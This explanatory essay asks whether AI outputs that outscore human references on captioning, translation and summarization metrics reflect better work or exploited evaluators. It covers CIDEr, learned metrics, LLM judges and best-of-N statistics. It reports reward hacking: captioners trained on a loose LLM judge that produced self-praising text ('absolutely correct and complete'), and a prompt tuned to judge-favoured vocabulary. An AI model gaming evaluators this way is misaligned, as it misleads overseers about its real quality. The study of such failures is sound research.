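# When AI Outputs Score Higher Than Human References: Better Work or an Exploited Evaluator?

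## Learned scores, human references and what a higher score can mean

Researchers who build systems that caption pictures, translate, summarize or answer questions need a way to tell whether a new version is better than the last one. They usually collect answers from people, treat those answers as correct, and score the system's output by comparing it with the human answers or by having another trained model grade it. The people's own work can be scored the same way. On many tasks AI systems now score higher than people, although it would be natural to read the human score as a ceiling. Sometimes the system's output is better than the human work, but the score can also rise for other reasons, and researchers can't distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

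*Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with three captions for a photograph of a fire hydrant. The two machine captions differ by one verb, with a red fire hydrant "spewing water on a street" in one and "spraying" it in the other. All three captions are accurate, but only the one written by a person says that the hydrant is busted and that the water is making a rainbow, surely the most interesting thing in the picture. CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption's wording with captions other people wrote for the same picture, gives the "spewing" caption 139.2, the "spraying" caption 205.2 and the human caption 120.5. Changing one verb to a near-synonym raised the score by 66 points, more than three times the gap between the human caption and the lower-scoring machine caption.

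### References and evaluators

A human reference is the human-made caption, summary, translation, recording or answer that a dataset treats as correct. Researchers also call it ground truth, though the term overstates the quality of some references. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote five captions for each picture in MSCOCO, a standard captioning dataset. Professional translation services supplied the references for the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. In CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news articles for summarization, the human summary is a series of highlights by the article's author, sometimes with a stray web address in it. Where a dataset pairs pictures with text from the web, the reference is whatever the web author put beside the picture.

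Most of the older scores are reference-based, which means they compare an output with one or more references. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, found that almost all commonly used metrics worked this way and counted greater similarity as greater quality. BLEU (for translation) and ROUGE (for summaries) use fixed formulas to count shared words and word sequences. If the reference has "the cat sat down", a translation with "the cat took a seat" loses points for the different wording.

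A learned metric replaces the formula with a trained model. COMET, for example, is trained on people's ratings of translations to predict the rating of a new one. A reference-free metric uses only the input and the output. CLIP-S scores a caption by how well it fits the picture, so a caption can, at least in principle, score higher for mentioning a rainbow that no other captioner mentioned.

Reward models are similar to learned metrics. Developers show people two outputs, such as two summaries of the same article, record which one each person picks, and train a model to predict the choice. The reward model can then score any summary, and developers often train the summarizer to raise that score.

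An LLM judge takes less work to set up, since someone only has to prompt a large language model to grade an answer from 1 to 10 or to say which of two answers is more helpful. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) notes that, unlike BLEU and ROUGE, such judges need no reference text. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports that they often agree with people better than the older metrics do, but it also lists biases related to an output's length and to how familiar its style is to the judging model.

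Win rates and retrieval precision are often reported alongside these evaluators. A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which one source's output is preferred to another's. If people choose the system's answer over the physician's in 70 of 100 pairs, the system's win rate is 70%. The comparison is blind if the people choosing do not know which answer came from a machine. Retrieval precision measures how often a retrieval model picks the correct match from a set of candidates, such as the one picture out of 100 that belongs to a given caption. P@1 is the share of trials in which the model's top choice is correct. When there are several correct matches, R-Precision is the share of the model's top R choices that are correct, where R is the number of correct matches.

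### Quality plus error

All of these scores fit one piece of bookkeeping. Let Q be the quality somebody actually wants, on the same scale as the score, and let B be the evaluator's error, positive when the evaluator is too generous. Then

S = Q + B

and the gap between a machine output and a human reference splits the same way:

S(machine) − S(human) = [Q(machine) − Q(human)] + [B(machine) − B(human)]

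The equation is true by definition, because B is whatever remains after subtracting Q from S. It is useful because it makes us ask which bracket a gap comes from. In the hydrant example, the left side is positive, but the quality bracket is negative for anyone who thinks the rainbow matters, so the error bracket must equal the score gap plus the loss in quality.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses the same split and notes that an error that is the same for every output does not change their ranking. A metric that gives every caption ten extra points is miscalibrated but still puts captions in the right order. If it gave the extra points only to machine captions, it would invalidate the comparison with human captions, and comparing machines only with one another would not reveal the problem. Wahi also warns that Q is an idealization. In practice, researchers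 substitute expert ratings or independent tests, which have their own errors.

There are four possible explanations when a machine output scores higher than a human reference. The simplest is that the output is better. People hurry and misread, so a system could sometimes write a better caption than a given crowdworker.

A system can also score higher because the human reference was poor. The quality bracket is positive here too, but only because Q(human) is low, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a careful person. A poor reference can also distort the score when the evaluator compares outputs against it. Gehrmann and colleagues describe table-to-text datasets in which the human text contains facts that are not in the table. A system that adds similar unsupported facts gains points by resembling the reference, so the reference's errors affect B as well as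 Q.

The consensus effect is the advantage that a typical output has over any single person's output when the score measures agreement with other people. Suppose five people describe the hydrant, and all of them mention the red hydrant, the water and the street, but each adds a different detail, such as the rainbow or a parked car. A caption with only the shared details agrees with everybody, while each human caption loses points for its added detail, however apt. This advantage belongs entirely to the error bracket, and it can appear even if nobody has tuned a system to the metric.

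Evaluator exploitation occurs when some process pushes outputs towards an evaluator's errors, and those errors raise the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an evaluator as a lossy compression of what people want. Very different behaviours can therefore get the same score, and optimization drifts towards the ones that are easy to produce. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as whatever scores well is kept. Wahi points out that it can happen through training, choosing among finished outputs, or rewriting a prompt. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had picked up vocabulary that the judge tended to reward, but the system was no more precise at finding defects, which was its actual job.

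Optimization pressure on a score is how hard a developer has trained a system, or selected its outputs, to raise that score. Over-optimization is the stage at which the score keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers have measured for reward models. A held-out evaluator is one that played no part in the training or selection. It is valuable because the outputs have not yet been optimized towards its particular mistakes.

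These explanations can all hold at once, so finding one cause does not rule out the others. A summarizer may well beat a string of newspaper highlights on quality, gain a little more by sounding typical, and gain still more by writing at a length that its reward model overvalues. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) came to a similar view of language-understanding benchmarks. It found flaws that favoured systems over people and concluded that the scores were no real evidence of superhuman performance, though they could not show that people were still ahead either.

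### Keeping the best of a hundred

Selecting the highest-scoring output can open a large gap between its score and its quality, even when the evaluator is unbiased. Suppose a system writes 100 outputs, an evaluator scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. Each output's quality, Q, and the evaluator's error, B, are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the score of any given output is right on average before selection.

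John D. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives 5.015 as the expected distance between the largest and smallest of 100 standard normal draws. By symmetry, the largest is expected to lie half that distance above the mean, at about 2.51. Variances add, so S has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41, and the winner's expected score is about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55.

Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* (2023) works through the same set-up with medical trials in place of AI outputs. A high score is the sum of quality and luck, which have identical distributions, so the best guess is that each supplied half. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is luck. The rest of this table comes from Cook's figures for smaller samples.

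| Outputs to choose from | Expected winning score | Of which quality | Of which error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

If a human reference has a quality of 2 and the evaluator scores it without error, it gets a 2. The winning machine output scores 1.55 points higher but is, on average, 0.23 points worse. Selection still helped, since a random output from this system has an expected quality of 0. But it raised the score twice as much as the quality, and in this case the difference was enough to reverse the comparison with the human reference.

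A noisier evaluator raises the best score while lowering the expected quality of the output that earned it. In general, the expected quality is the score multiplied by the ratio of the variance of Q to the variance of S. In Neyman's example, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, so the ratio falls to a tenth. The best of 100 outputs would then score about 7.9, more than double the earlier figure, but its expected quality would be 0.8.

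So far the errors have followed a normal distribution. *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?* (Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, 2023) explains why this matters a great deal. (Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it.) Normal distributions thin out so fast that, among draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 in 100 reach 5. A high total is therefore very unlikely to come from one enormous error, and the typical high scorer has a fair amount of both quality and error. A heavy-tailed distribution thins out more slowly than any exponential curve, so single huge values are less rare. If B has heavier tails than Q, most outputs with extreme scores have one extreme error.

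In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when Q and B are independent and B has a sufficiently heavier tail than Q, the expected quality of outputs above a score threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. In that limit, selecting by score does no better than picking at random, although milder selection may help.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens in best-of-N selection when quality has an upper bound. With normally distributed errors, quality keeps rising towards the bound as the number of candidates grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off below the bound. With heavy-tailed errors, it rises and then falls back to the average. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, the heaviest-tailed errors tested produced this decline at every level of correlation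 between score and quality.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that Q and B are independent. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post objected that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in different situations. For example, smiling faces are good evidence of happy people until the world fills up with lifelike dummies. Errors of that kind occur in particular situations, which a search can find. Thomas and Kwa accepted that independence was a strong assumption, but they had wanted to show that selection can fail even when error and quality are unrelated.

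Gui and colleagues show that if the errors vary most among the poor outputs, choosing the highest-scoring output can be worse than choosing at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. The highest scores then go to bad outputs whose errors happened to raise their scores. In one simulation where selection failed, the evaluator still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83. Averages over all outputs hide this problem because, with 64 candidates, about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores.

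Present evidence suggests that real evaluators don't behave like this very often. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions that mostly looked close to normal, which suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on real pools of answers in several subjects and found that failures at the top of the score range were rare and occurred only in code generation. A complete collapse of quality looks like the exception, but whenever someone selects on a noisy score, the ordinary discount applies because part of the winning score is luck.

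### How often metrics favour machines

The hydrant could be an unlucky picture. To see how general the pattern was, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, compared machine and human text across translation, summarization and captioning. They called their system Billboards: leaderboards that rank metrics as well as the systems the metrics score. For every task they had ratings from trained evaluators who followed a written rubric. They held one human version out, scored it against the other human versions as if it were a system's output, and fitted this equation for each metric:

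score = β₀ × (1 if the text is a machine's, 0 if a person's) + β₁ × (expert rating) + (effect of the test item) + noise

The coefficient β₀ is the extra score a machine text gets over a human text that the experts rated equally good. It estimates the error bracket above, using expert ratings in place of Q. It is measured in standard deviations of the metric's scores, and a value of 0 means no bias toward either kind of text.

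| Task | Word-overlap metric | Learned metric with references | Reference-free metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | BLEU 0.62 | COMET 0.27 | COMET-QE 0.13 |
| English–German translation | BLEU 0.33 | COMET 0.08 | COMET-QE −0.17 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | ROUGE-L 0.33 | COMET −0.17 | COMET-QE 0.02 |
| Image captions (MSCOCO) | CIDEr 0.43 | RefCLIP-S 0.09 | CLIP-S −0.04 |

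Most of the metrics overrated machines. In Chinese–English translation all of them did, and the word-overlap metrics were among the worst. Kasai and colleagues suggest that this is a consensus effect, in which a good human version that differs from the references gets a low score because human text is more varied. Reference-free metrics generally had smaller coefficients, which fits that explanation.

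The result for Prism-src fits this explanation less well, because the metric uses no reference but had the largest coefficients in both translation tasks, 1.13 and 1.46. Prism-src scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns it given the source sentence, so it may well reward typical wording even without references.

The choice of human text also mattered. When the researchers swapped the two human translations, so that the former reference was the one being scored, BLEU's coefficient for Chinese–English fell from 0.62 to 0.30. Results were most mixed for summarization, where several metrics were neutral or favored the human text. Kasai and colleagues suggest this may be because the human summaries were the noisy highlights.

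The systems in that study date from 2021 or earlier, so its coefficients are out of date. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar with an LLM judge. People and the judge rated human and AI stories on 11 dimensions of creativity, with authorship hidden. People found the two sets largely indistinguishable, apart from small advantages for the AI stories on authenticity and elaboration. The judge strongly favoured the AI stories and gave every one of them a perfect score on several dimensions, including originality.

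That bias is not universal. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) had a language model rewrite human documents and then asked an LLM judge how relevant each version was to a search query. The rewritten versions got no higher grades than the originals, even though the writer and the judge came from the same model family. The experiment covered only one such pairing. Style matters less to relevance than to creativity, which may be why the rewrites gained nothing.

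## Image captions that beat human captions on CIDEr

Captioning is a convenient place to start because CIDEr is a formula that readers can work through by hand. It uses counts of words and word sequences, with no trained model. Researchers have also used it to score human captions since 2015, so there is a long record of machine captions scoring higher than human ones.

### How the formula works

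Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted to measure how closely a caption matches the way most people describe a picture. They knew that this was not the same as measuring how good the caption is. "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like," they wrote, and they built CIDEr to measure human-likeness. It compares a candidate caption with several human captions of the same picture, in four steps:

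1. Break every caption into its sequences of one, two, three and four words. "A red hydrant" contains "a", "red", "hydrant", "a red", "red hydrant" and "a red hydrant".
2. Give each sequence a weight that grows with its frequency in the caption and its rarity in the dataset. The rarity part is log(N / Nₖ), where N is the number of pictures and Nₖ is the number whose human captions contain the sequence. "A" turns up with almost every picture, so on its own it weighs next to nothing.
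3. Treat each caption's weights as a vector and take the cosine between the candidate and each human caption. The cosine is 1 if the two captions contain the same sequences in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none. Average over the human captions.
4. Do this separately for each sequence length and average the four results.

Mentioning a detail like the rainbow can lower a caption's score. Suppose we count only single words and use invented weights of 5 for "hydrant", 3 for "water", 2 for "street" and 6 for "rainbow". If a caption and a reference both contain just hydrant, water and street, their cosine is 1. Adding "rainbow" to the caption leaves the overlap at 5² + 3² + 2² = 38 but makes the caption's vector longer, so the cosine drops to 38 / √(38 × 74) = 0.72. If one of four references also mentions the rainbow, the caption with the rainbow averages 0.79 and the caption without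 it averages 0.93. Mentioning the rainbow raises the average only if more than half of the references mention it too.

Vedantam and colleagues expected people to game the metric, so they designed a version that is harder to exploit, CIDEr-D, which the MSCOCO evaluation server uses. CIDEr-D limits the credit for repeating a phrase and multiplies each match by exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in word count between the candidate caption and the reference. It then multiplies the result by 10, and papers often multiply that by another 100. On that scale, a caption identical to all its references would get 1,000, so a score of 100 is a tenth of the maximum.

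"CIDEr: Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation" tested the original formula against people's judgments of similarity. Workers read three sentences, without seeing the picture, and chose which of two was more like the third. With 48 references per picture, CIDEr chose the same sentence as the workers 84% of the time. When one sentence came from a person and the other from a machine, it agreed with them 92.1% of the time. That was the lowest figure of the four metrics tested, though all four did well against the crude machine captions of the time.

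BERTScore and CLIPScore, by contrast, are learned metrics. BERTScore uses the language model BERT to represent each word by a vector that depends on its context. It then pairs each word with its closest counterpart in a reference, so "spewing" can get credit for matching "spraying". CLIPScore, the reference-free metric called CLIP-S earlier, uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. CLIP turns the picture and the caption into vectors, and the score depends on the cosine between them. Unlike COMET, neither metric was trained on people's ratings.

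### Scoring people by leaving one caption out

To score people, researchers take one human caption out of the set, treat it as if a system had written it, and compare it with the rest. With C captions per picture, the human score on a metric M is

human score = (1/C) × [M(caption 1, all others) + … + M(caption C, all others)]

A system should also be scored against only C − 1 references at a time, because an extra reference can raise some scores. In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) used BLEU to score their captioner against five references and human captions against four, then added the average gain from a fifth reference to the human score.

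Vedantam and colleagues ranked 48 human captions of one photograph in this way. "A man is fishing in a canoe on a lake" came first, "A man is out fishing from a canoe on a tranquil morning" came 38th, and "A lone fisherman in a rowboat on an empty lake" came last. Some low scores were deserved, such as that of the 47th caption, which has a man "rowing a man in a river". But the 38th caption lost points because "tranquil morning" was an unusual phrase.

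In 2015 the organizers of the MSCOCO image captioning challenge ranked people alongside 15 systems. People came 13th of 16 by BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, and 6th by CIDEr. Human judges, however, rated 63.8% of the human captions as good as or better than a human reference, compared with 27.3% of the best system's captions. Vinyals and colleagues, whose system shared first place, concluded that the field needed better metrics.

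### Training a captioner on its own score

Until then, developers had mostly trained captioners to predict the next word of a human caption. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, added a second stage that trained directly on CIDEr. For each training picture, the captioner produces one caption by drawing words at random from its own predicted probabilities and another by always taking the most probable word. The formula scores both. If the random caption gets 120 and the other gets 100, training makes the words of the random caption more likely. If it gets only 80, training makes them less likely. At word t, the gradient of the training loss is

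[r(random caption) − r(most-probable caption)] × (pₜ − 1ₜ)

where r is the CIDEr score, pₜ is the list of predicted word probabilities and 1ₜ is a list with a 1 at the word drawn and 0 everywhere else. Nothing in this procedure is specific to CIDEr, so the researchers also tried other metrics as the reward. The first row below gives the captioner's scores after next-word training alone, and the other rows show how far those scores moved after further training on each metric.

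| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| Then on CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| Then on BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Then on ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| Then on METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric rose most for the captioner trained on it. Training on METEOR, a word-matching metric that also accepts synonyms, raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered the other three scores, which is hard to see as better captioning. Training on CIDEr raised all four scores. That is more encouraging, but the metrics are not independent checks, because they all compare words with the same human captions.

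Some of the improvement was probably real. For an image of a blue boat in an odd place beside a building, one set of captioners trained only to predict the next word produced "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it". After CIDEr training, the top caption was "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". Rennie and colleagues also found weaknesses in the metric. When they left the end-of-sentence marker out of the calculation, training produced trivial fragments such as "with a" and "and a".

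*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2017) trained its system on CIDEr and raised the top CIDEr score on the MSCOCO leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7. Training on CIDEr then became routine, and by 2021 the human entry ranked about 250th on the leaderboard. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still used CIDEr as the reward, although other developers had switched to rewards from retrieval models or CLIP.

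### What raters saw in the same captions

Kasai and colleagues, who supplied the hydrant example, tested whether 249 systems could really be better than people. They took 500 MSCOCO test pictures and collected five captions for each, one from a person and four from well-known systems. They shuffled the captions so raters didn't know where each came from. One rater scored every caption for a picture, and a second checked the scores and changed them where necessary.

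The rubric had two main scores, each from 1 to 5. Precision measured how accurately the caption described the picture, and recall measured how much of the important content it covered. Raters corrected any factual error before judging recall, so that one mistake would not lower both scores. The caption "there is something on something" gets 5 for precision and 1 for recall. The total was the average of the two scores, minus small penalties for clumsy English, wordiness or offensive remarks about people.

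| Captions | Precision | Recall | Total | CIDEr | BERTScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 | 0.938 | 0.791 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 | 0.946 | 0.784 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 138.4 | 0.945 | 0.779 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 | 0.945 | 0.771 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 | 0.939 | 0.746 |

CIDEr ranked the four systems in the same order as the raters did, but it placed the human captions fourth of five, while the raters placed them clearly first. BERTScore ranked the human captions last, so replacing exact word matches with a trained network did not help. CLIPScore, which scores captions against the image, ranked the human captions first, but by only 0.007.

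The largest gap between people and the best system was in recall, and the systems did worst on unusual pictures. One photograph shows a man next to a clothed dummy, but all four systems described two men in a room or next to each other. Another shows a tennis player celebrating, and all four mentioned only a man holding a racket on a court. A system trained on thousands of ordinary tennis photographs will be right most of the time with a caption like that, but here the caption leaves out the celebration, which might be why someone took the photograph.

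The raters were four of the paper's authors, which is a real weakness, and the authors had also written the rubric. Shuffling the captions hides their source, but someone who has read hundreds of them may well learn to spot the human ones by their odd details and spelling mistakes. However, the raters' scores were consistent (kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall), and the 2015 judges had also preferred human captions by a wide margin.

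Kasai and colleagues made another choice that favoured people. For 13% of the pictures, the human caption they first drew would have scored below 4.0, so they drew another. They wanted to estimate what a person making a reasonable effort can do, and some MSCOCO workers had plainly not made one. They didn't replace the systems' worst captions. But to account for the whole gap of 0.31 between people and VinVL-large, the discarded captions would have had to average about 2 out of 5, which is 0.31 / 0.13 = 2.4 points less than their replacements. Some may have been that bad, but most probably weren't.

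The replacements also make it harder to blame the low human CIDEr score of 111.5 on careless work, because that score is for the improved set of human captions.

### The advantage of being in the middle

Much of the discrepancy follows from comparing one person with other people. Think of each caption as a point, and suppose that human captions of a picture scatter independently around a shared center c. Let v be their variance, meaning the expected squared distance between a caption and the center. For captions X and Y by two different people,

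E|X − Y|² = E|X − c|² + E|Y − c|² = 2v

The cross term disappears because the two captions vary independently. A caption exactly at the center has no scatter, so its expected squared distance from a human caption is only v, half the expected squared distance between two human captions.

A system can beat people without hitting the center. If it always misses by a squared distance e, its expected squared distance from a human caption is v + e, which is less than the 2v expected between two human captions as long as e is smaller than v. It can make the same mistake every time and still win, provided the mistake is smaller than the ordinary variation among human captions. Collecting more references doesn't remove this advantage. Averaging over 40 references instead of 4 reduces the noise, but the expected squared distance is still 2v for a person and v for the center.

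CIDEr uses cosines instead of distances, which can give a central caption a larger advantage. If pairs of human captions have an average cosine of s, the best central vector has an average cosine of √s with those captions. The human score of 111.5 is about 0.11 of the maximum, and √0.11 is about 0.33, so a perfectly central caption could score something like 330. Probably no real sentence has that exact vector, and the calculation ignores the cap on repeated phrases. But a caption could still score well above the human score just by being typical.

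Captioning models tend to write typical captions even without training on CIDEr, because predicting the next word teaches them what people usually write. Vinyals and colleagues found that their system's most probable caption was an exact copy of a training caption 80% of the time. Of the four systems in the table above, only Up-Down had no CIDEr training. It scored about the same as people on CIDEr (110.7 to 111.5), but raters scored it 0.68 points lower than people. This looks like the consensus effect occurring without direct optimization for CIDEr.

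CIDEr training adds to the advantage that captioners get from typical wording. In Rennie and colleagues' experiment, it raised an otherwise unchanged captioner's score by about 15 points. VinVL-large scored 30 points higher than human captions, but nobody can divide that lead neatly between typical wording and CIDEr training, because the system also recognized objects better than its predecessors.

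CIDEr was designed to measure agreement with the consensus among human captions, and the systems agreed with it more than individual people did. Their higher scores can fairly be defended as correct by that measure, but they don't justify reading the leaderboard as a ranking of quality. Even as a measure of human-likeness, CIDEr did not match people's judgements. The 2015 judges rated 35.2% of the human captions as similar to a human description, compared with at most 23.4% of the captions from any of the top five systems.

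Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, ran the leave-one-out comparison on several datasets, with the same number of references for people and systems. On MSCOCO, the system beat people on all five metrics they tried, including CIDEr (105 to 88), BLEU (30.3 to 19.5) and BERTScore (0.61 to 0.55). On VATEX, a set of videos with ten captions each, the English system led on BLEU (30.6 to 24.1) but trailed people on CIDEr (59 to 63). The researchers had trained a fairly basic captioner for this test, and its e in the arithmetic above may have been too large.

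They also damaged a set of human captions to see which changes mattered. Turning every "woman" into "man" lowered CIDEr from 89.6 to 88.9, a drop that a developer would hardly notice. Replacing every "a" with a meaningless token lowered it to 49.0, about the same drop as replacing an equal number of randomly chosen content words. "A" has almost no weight by itself, but it appears in many of the longer sequences.

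In a third test, Caglayan and colleagues used one sentence as the caption for every picture in the dataset. On MSCOCO, "A pizza is sitting on top of a table" got a BLEU-4 score of 9.1, where a strong system gets 34.4, and a CIDEr score of 7, against 106. So CIDEr requires a caption to fit its own picture, and the systems outscored the human captions by producing the expected sentence for each picture, not one bland sentence for all of them. Caglayan and colleagues advised against using leave-one-out scores to claim that a system had reached human level.

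### When people began to prefer the machine

The captions in those studies were about ten words long. Newer models can describe a picture in a paragraph or more, and human raters have reached a different verdict on these longer captions. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song et al., 2025) collected 6,522 votes on pairs of detailed captions between October 2024 and February 2025. Captions from 14 models competed with human captions from DOCCI, a dataset of photographs with long, carefully written descriptions. Raters saw two anonymous captions and chose the better one or declared a tie.

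The researchers ranked the contestants by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. The model gives each contestant a strength so that the chance of A beating B is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are their strengths. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked level with or slightly above the human descriptions, and most open-weight models ranked well below.

The standard of the human captions was much higher than in MSCOCO, so careless references are a poor explanation here. In one example, a puppy with a red leash lies under a tree. The DOCCI writer described the leash as "leading to the bottom of the image", whereas GPT-4o noted that it was attached to the collar and trailed across the grass, and mentioned a house in the background. Cheng and colleagues found that even expert human writers sometimes overlooked such details.

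Length could have distorted the votes, since a longer caption can look more thorough. Raters had instructions not to favor captions for being longer, to vote against a noticeably overlong caption when two were similar in quality, and to penalize invented objects heavily. GPT-4o's captions were closer in length to the human ones than any other model's, so length probably doesn't explain its result. Length may have mattered more for wordier models. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 417 words in a related automatic test, compared with 116 for GPT-4o, and raters with different instructions might have rated it higher or lower.

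The choice of raters is a more serious concern. All were graduate students in natural language processing, including the paper's first four authors. They presumably knew what model prose looks like, and a few human descriptions contained slips such as "yahct" that a model would be unlikely to make. It is unclear whether recognizing the human descriptions would have made raters favor them or mark them down. When two raters judged the same pair, they agreed 78% of the time. With ties counted, agreement was only 62% for contestants of nearly equal rank, such as GPT-4o and the human describers. The votes support a claim that GPT-4o had caught up with careful human describers, but they are weaker evidence that it had overtaken them.

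The models still had trouble with unusual scenes. One read a clock as 1:53 when it showed about 1:07. Another described a row of painted tomato slices as shields, and a third attributed a raised paw to the cat in the picture when it belonged to a second cat outside the frame. These mistakes resembled the ones from 2021, but the rest of the description was now more often good enough to make up for them.

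Cheng and colleagues used each metric to pick the winners of the same contests and compared the results with the human votes. Their test rules out the possibility that CIDEr's rankings had been right all along and that people's judgments had finally come to match them.

| Evaluator | Share of votes matched | Rank correlation with the raters' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.57 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.28 |
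| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 0.42 |
| Always choosing the longer caption | 58.5% | 0.71 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with a human reference | 62.7% | 0.94 |

A negative correlation means that the metric tended to rank better models lower. The length penalty in CIDEr-D may be part of the problem. Between two ten-word captions, a difference of three words lowers the match score by 12%. Between two 100-word captions, a difference of 20 words is not unusual, but it multiplies the score by exp(−400/72), or about 0.004, which removes nearly all the credit. There are also many more ways to say the same thing in a long caption. CLIPScore did even worse, although in 2021 it had been the fairest metric for human captions when the captions were short.

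### Results from 2026

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the 2026 studies support the same conclusion, some more strongly than others. *MONET* (2026), which presents a large dataset for training image generators, reports a human vote on pairs of captions across 5,000 images. Long captions from Gemini and the open model InternVL3-8B ranked above the images' original captions, which are probably easier to beat than DOCCI's purpose-written descriptions. The instructions told voters to watch for invented content in longer captions, so the models did not win simply because nobody was checking for it.

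*RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) compared captions from a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, with captions from human experts. The model won more than half of the comparisons under CapArena's rules, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A language model had written the human captions from three people's spoken descriptions of each picture. In a separate study, recruited experts ranked the RubiCap model above all the baselines, so the result does not rest on automatic judges alone.

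This captioner was trained with a checklist for each picture. Five other models wrote captions, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then identified details that at least three of the five had mentioned and the captioner had missed or got wrong. It turned these details into yes-or-no questions weighted from 1 to 3. The reward was the weighted share of the questions that the captioner's next attempts satisfied. Agreement is still part of the target, but now it is agreement between models. A detail that only one of the five mentioned would not count, so the rainbow could be left out again.

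In *VCap* (2026), human annotators ranked captions for 500 images written by five current models, including GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Pro. The paper's own captioner came first, with captions three to four times as long as those of the commercial models. The ranking included no human-written captions, so it doesn't show how these models compare with people.

Huang and colleagues also trained some smaller captioners with a looser reward, a score from 0 to 10 that a judge gave each caption after comparing it with a reference. The captioners stopped describing the pictures and produced text such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete," which the judge scored highly. When GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, was the judge, one of these captioners won only 4.0% of its comparisons with the human experts.

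## Captions that retrieve images better than human captions

CIDEr can lower a caption's score for mentioning the rainbow, because few other captioners mentioned it. A retrieval test should reward that detail if no other picture in the set shares it, because the test measures whether a retrieval model can use the caption to pick out the right picture. The score uses no reference captions, so a typical caption has no built-in advantage. But the score depends on how a trained model responds to captions, and a caption can help the model find the picture without helping a person do so.

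### How the test works

The retriever is usually CLIP, the model that CLIPScore uses. It scores how well a caption matches each picture by taking the dot product of their vectors, then picks the picture with the highest score. Random guessing among 100 candidates would give a P@1 (the share of correct picks) of 1%.

What the test measures depends on the other candidates, which researchers call distractors. The caption "a red fire hydrant" is probably enough to pick out the right photograph from 99 random others. But if the distractors are nine other frames from the same video, they all show the hydrant, so the caption has to mention something that changed between frames.

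### Training on the retriever's choice

Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, trained captioners to do well on this test. They started with ClipCap, which passes CLIP's representation of a picture to the language model GPT-2 and had already learned to imitate human captions. In each round ClipCap captioned a picture, and CLIP looked for that picture among 100 candidates, 99 of them random distractors. The reward was

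R(c, i, D) = log [ e^match(c, i) / Σ e^match(c, i′) ]

where c is the caption, i the right picture and D the set of distractors, and the sum runs over the right picture and all the distractors. The fraction turns CLIP's match scores into a probability for the right picture. If all 100 pictures match the caption equally well, the probability is 1/100 and the reward is −4.6. If the right picture's match is 5 higher than every other, the probability is 148 / (148 + 99) = 0.60 and the reward is −0.5. The reward approaches 0 as the probability approaches 1.

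The training step resembles the one Rennie and colleagues used for CIDEr, except that it compares each caption's reward with the running average of earlier rewards. CLIP does not change, and the procedure needs only pictures, not human captions.

The researchers trained one captioner on COCO (the MSCOCO pictures from the last section) and another on Conceptual Captions, which pairs web pictures with their alt-text, the descriptions web authors attach to them. They then measured P@1 on both datasets and on several others that neither captioner had trained on.

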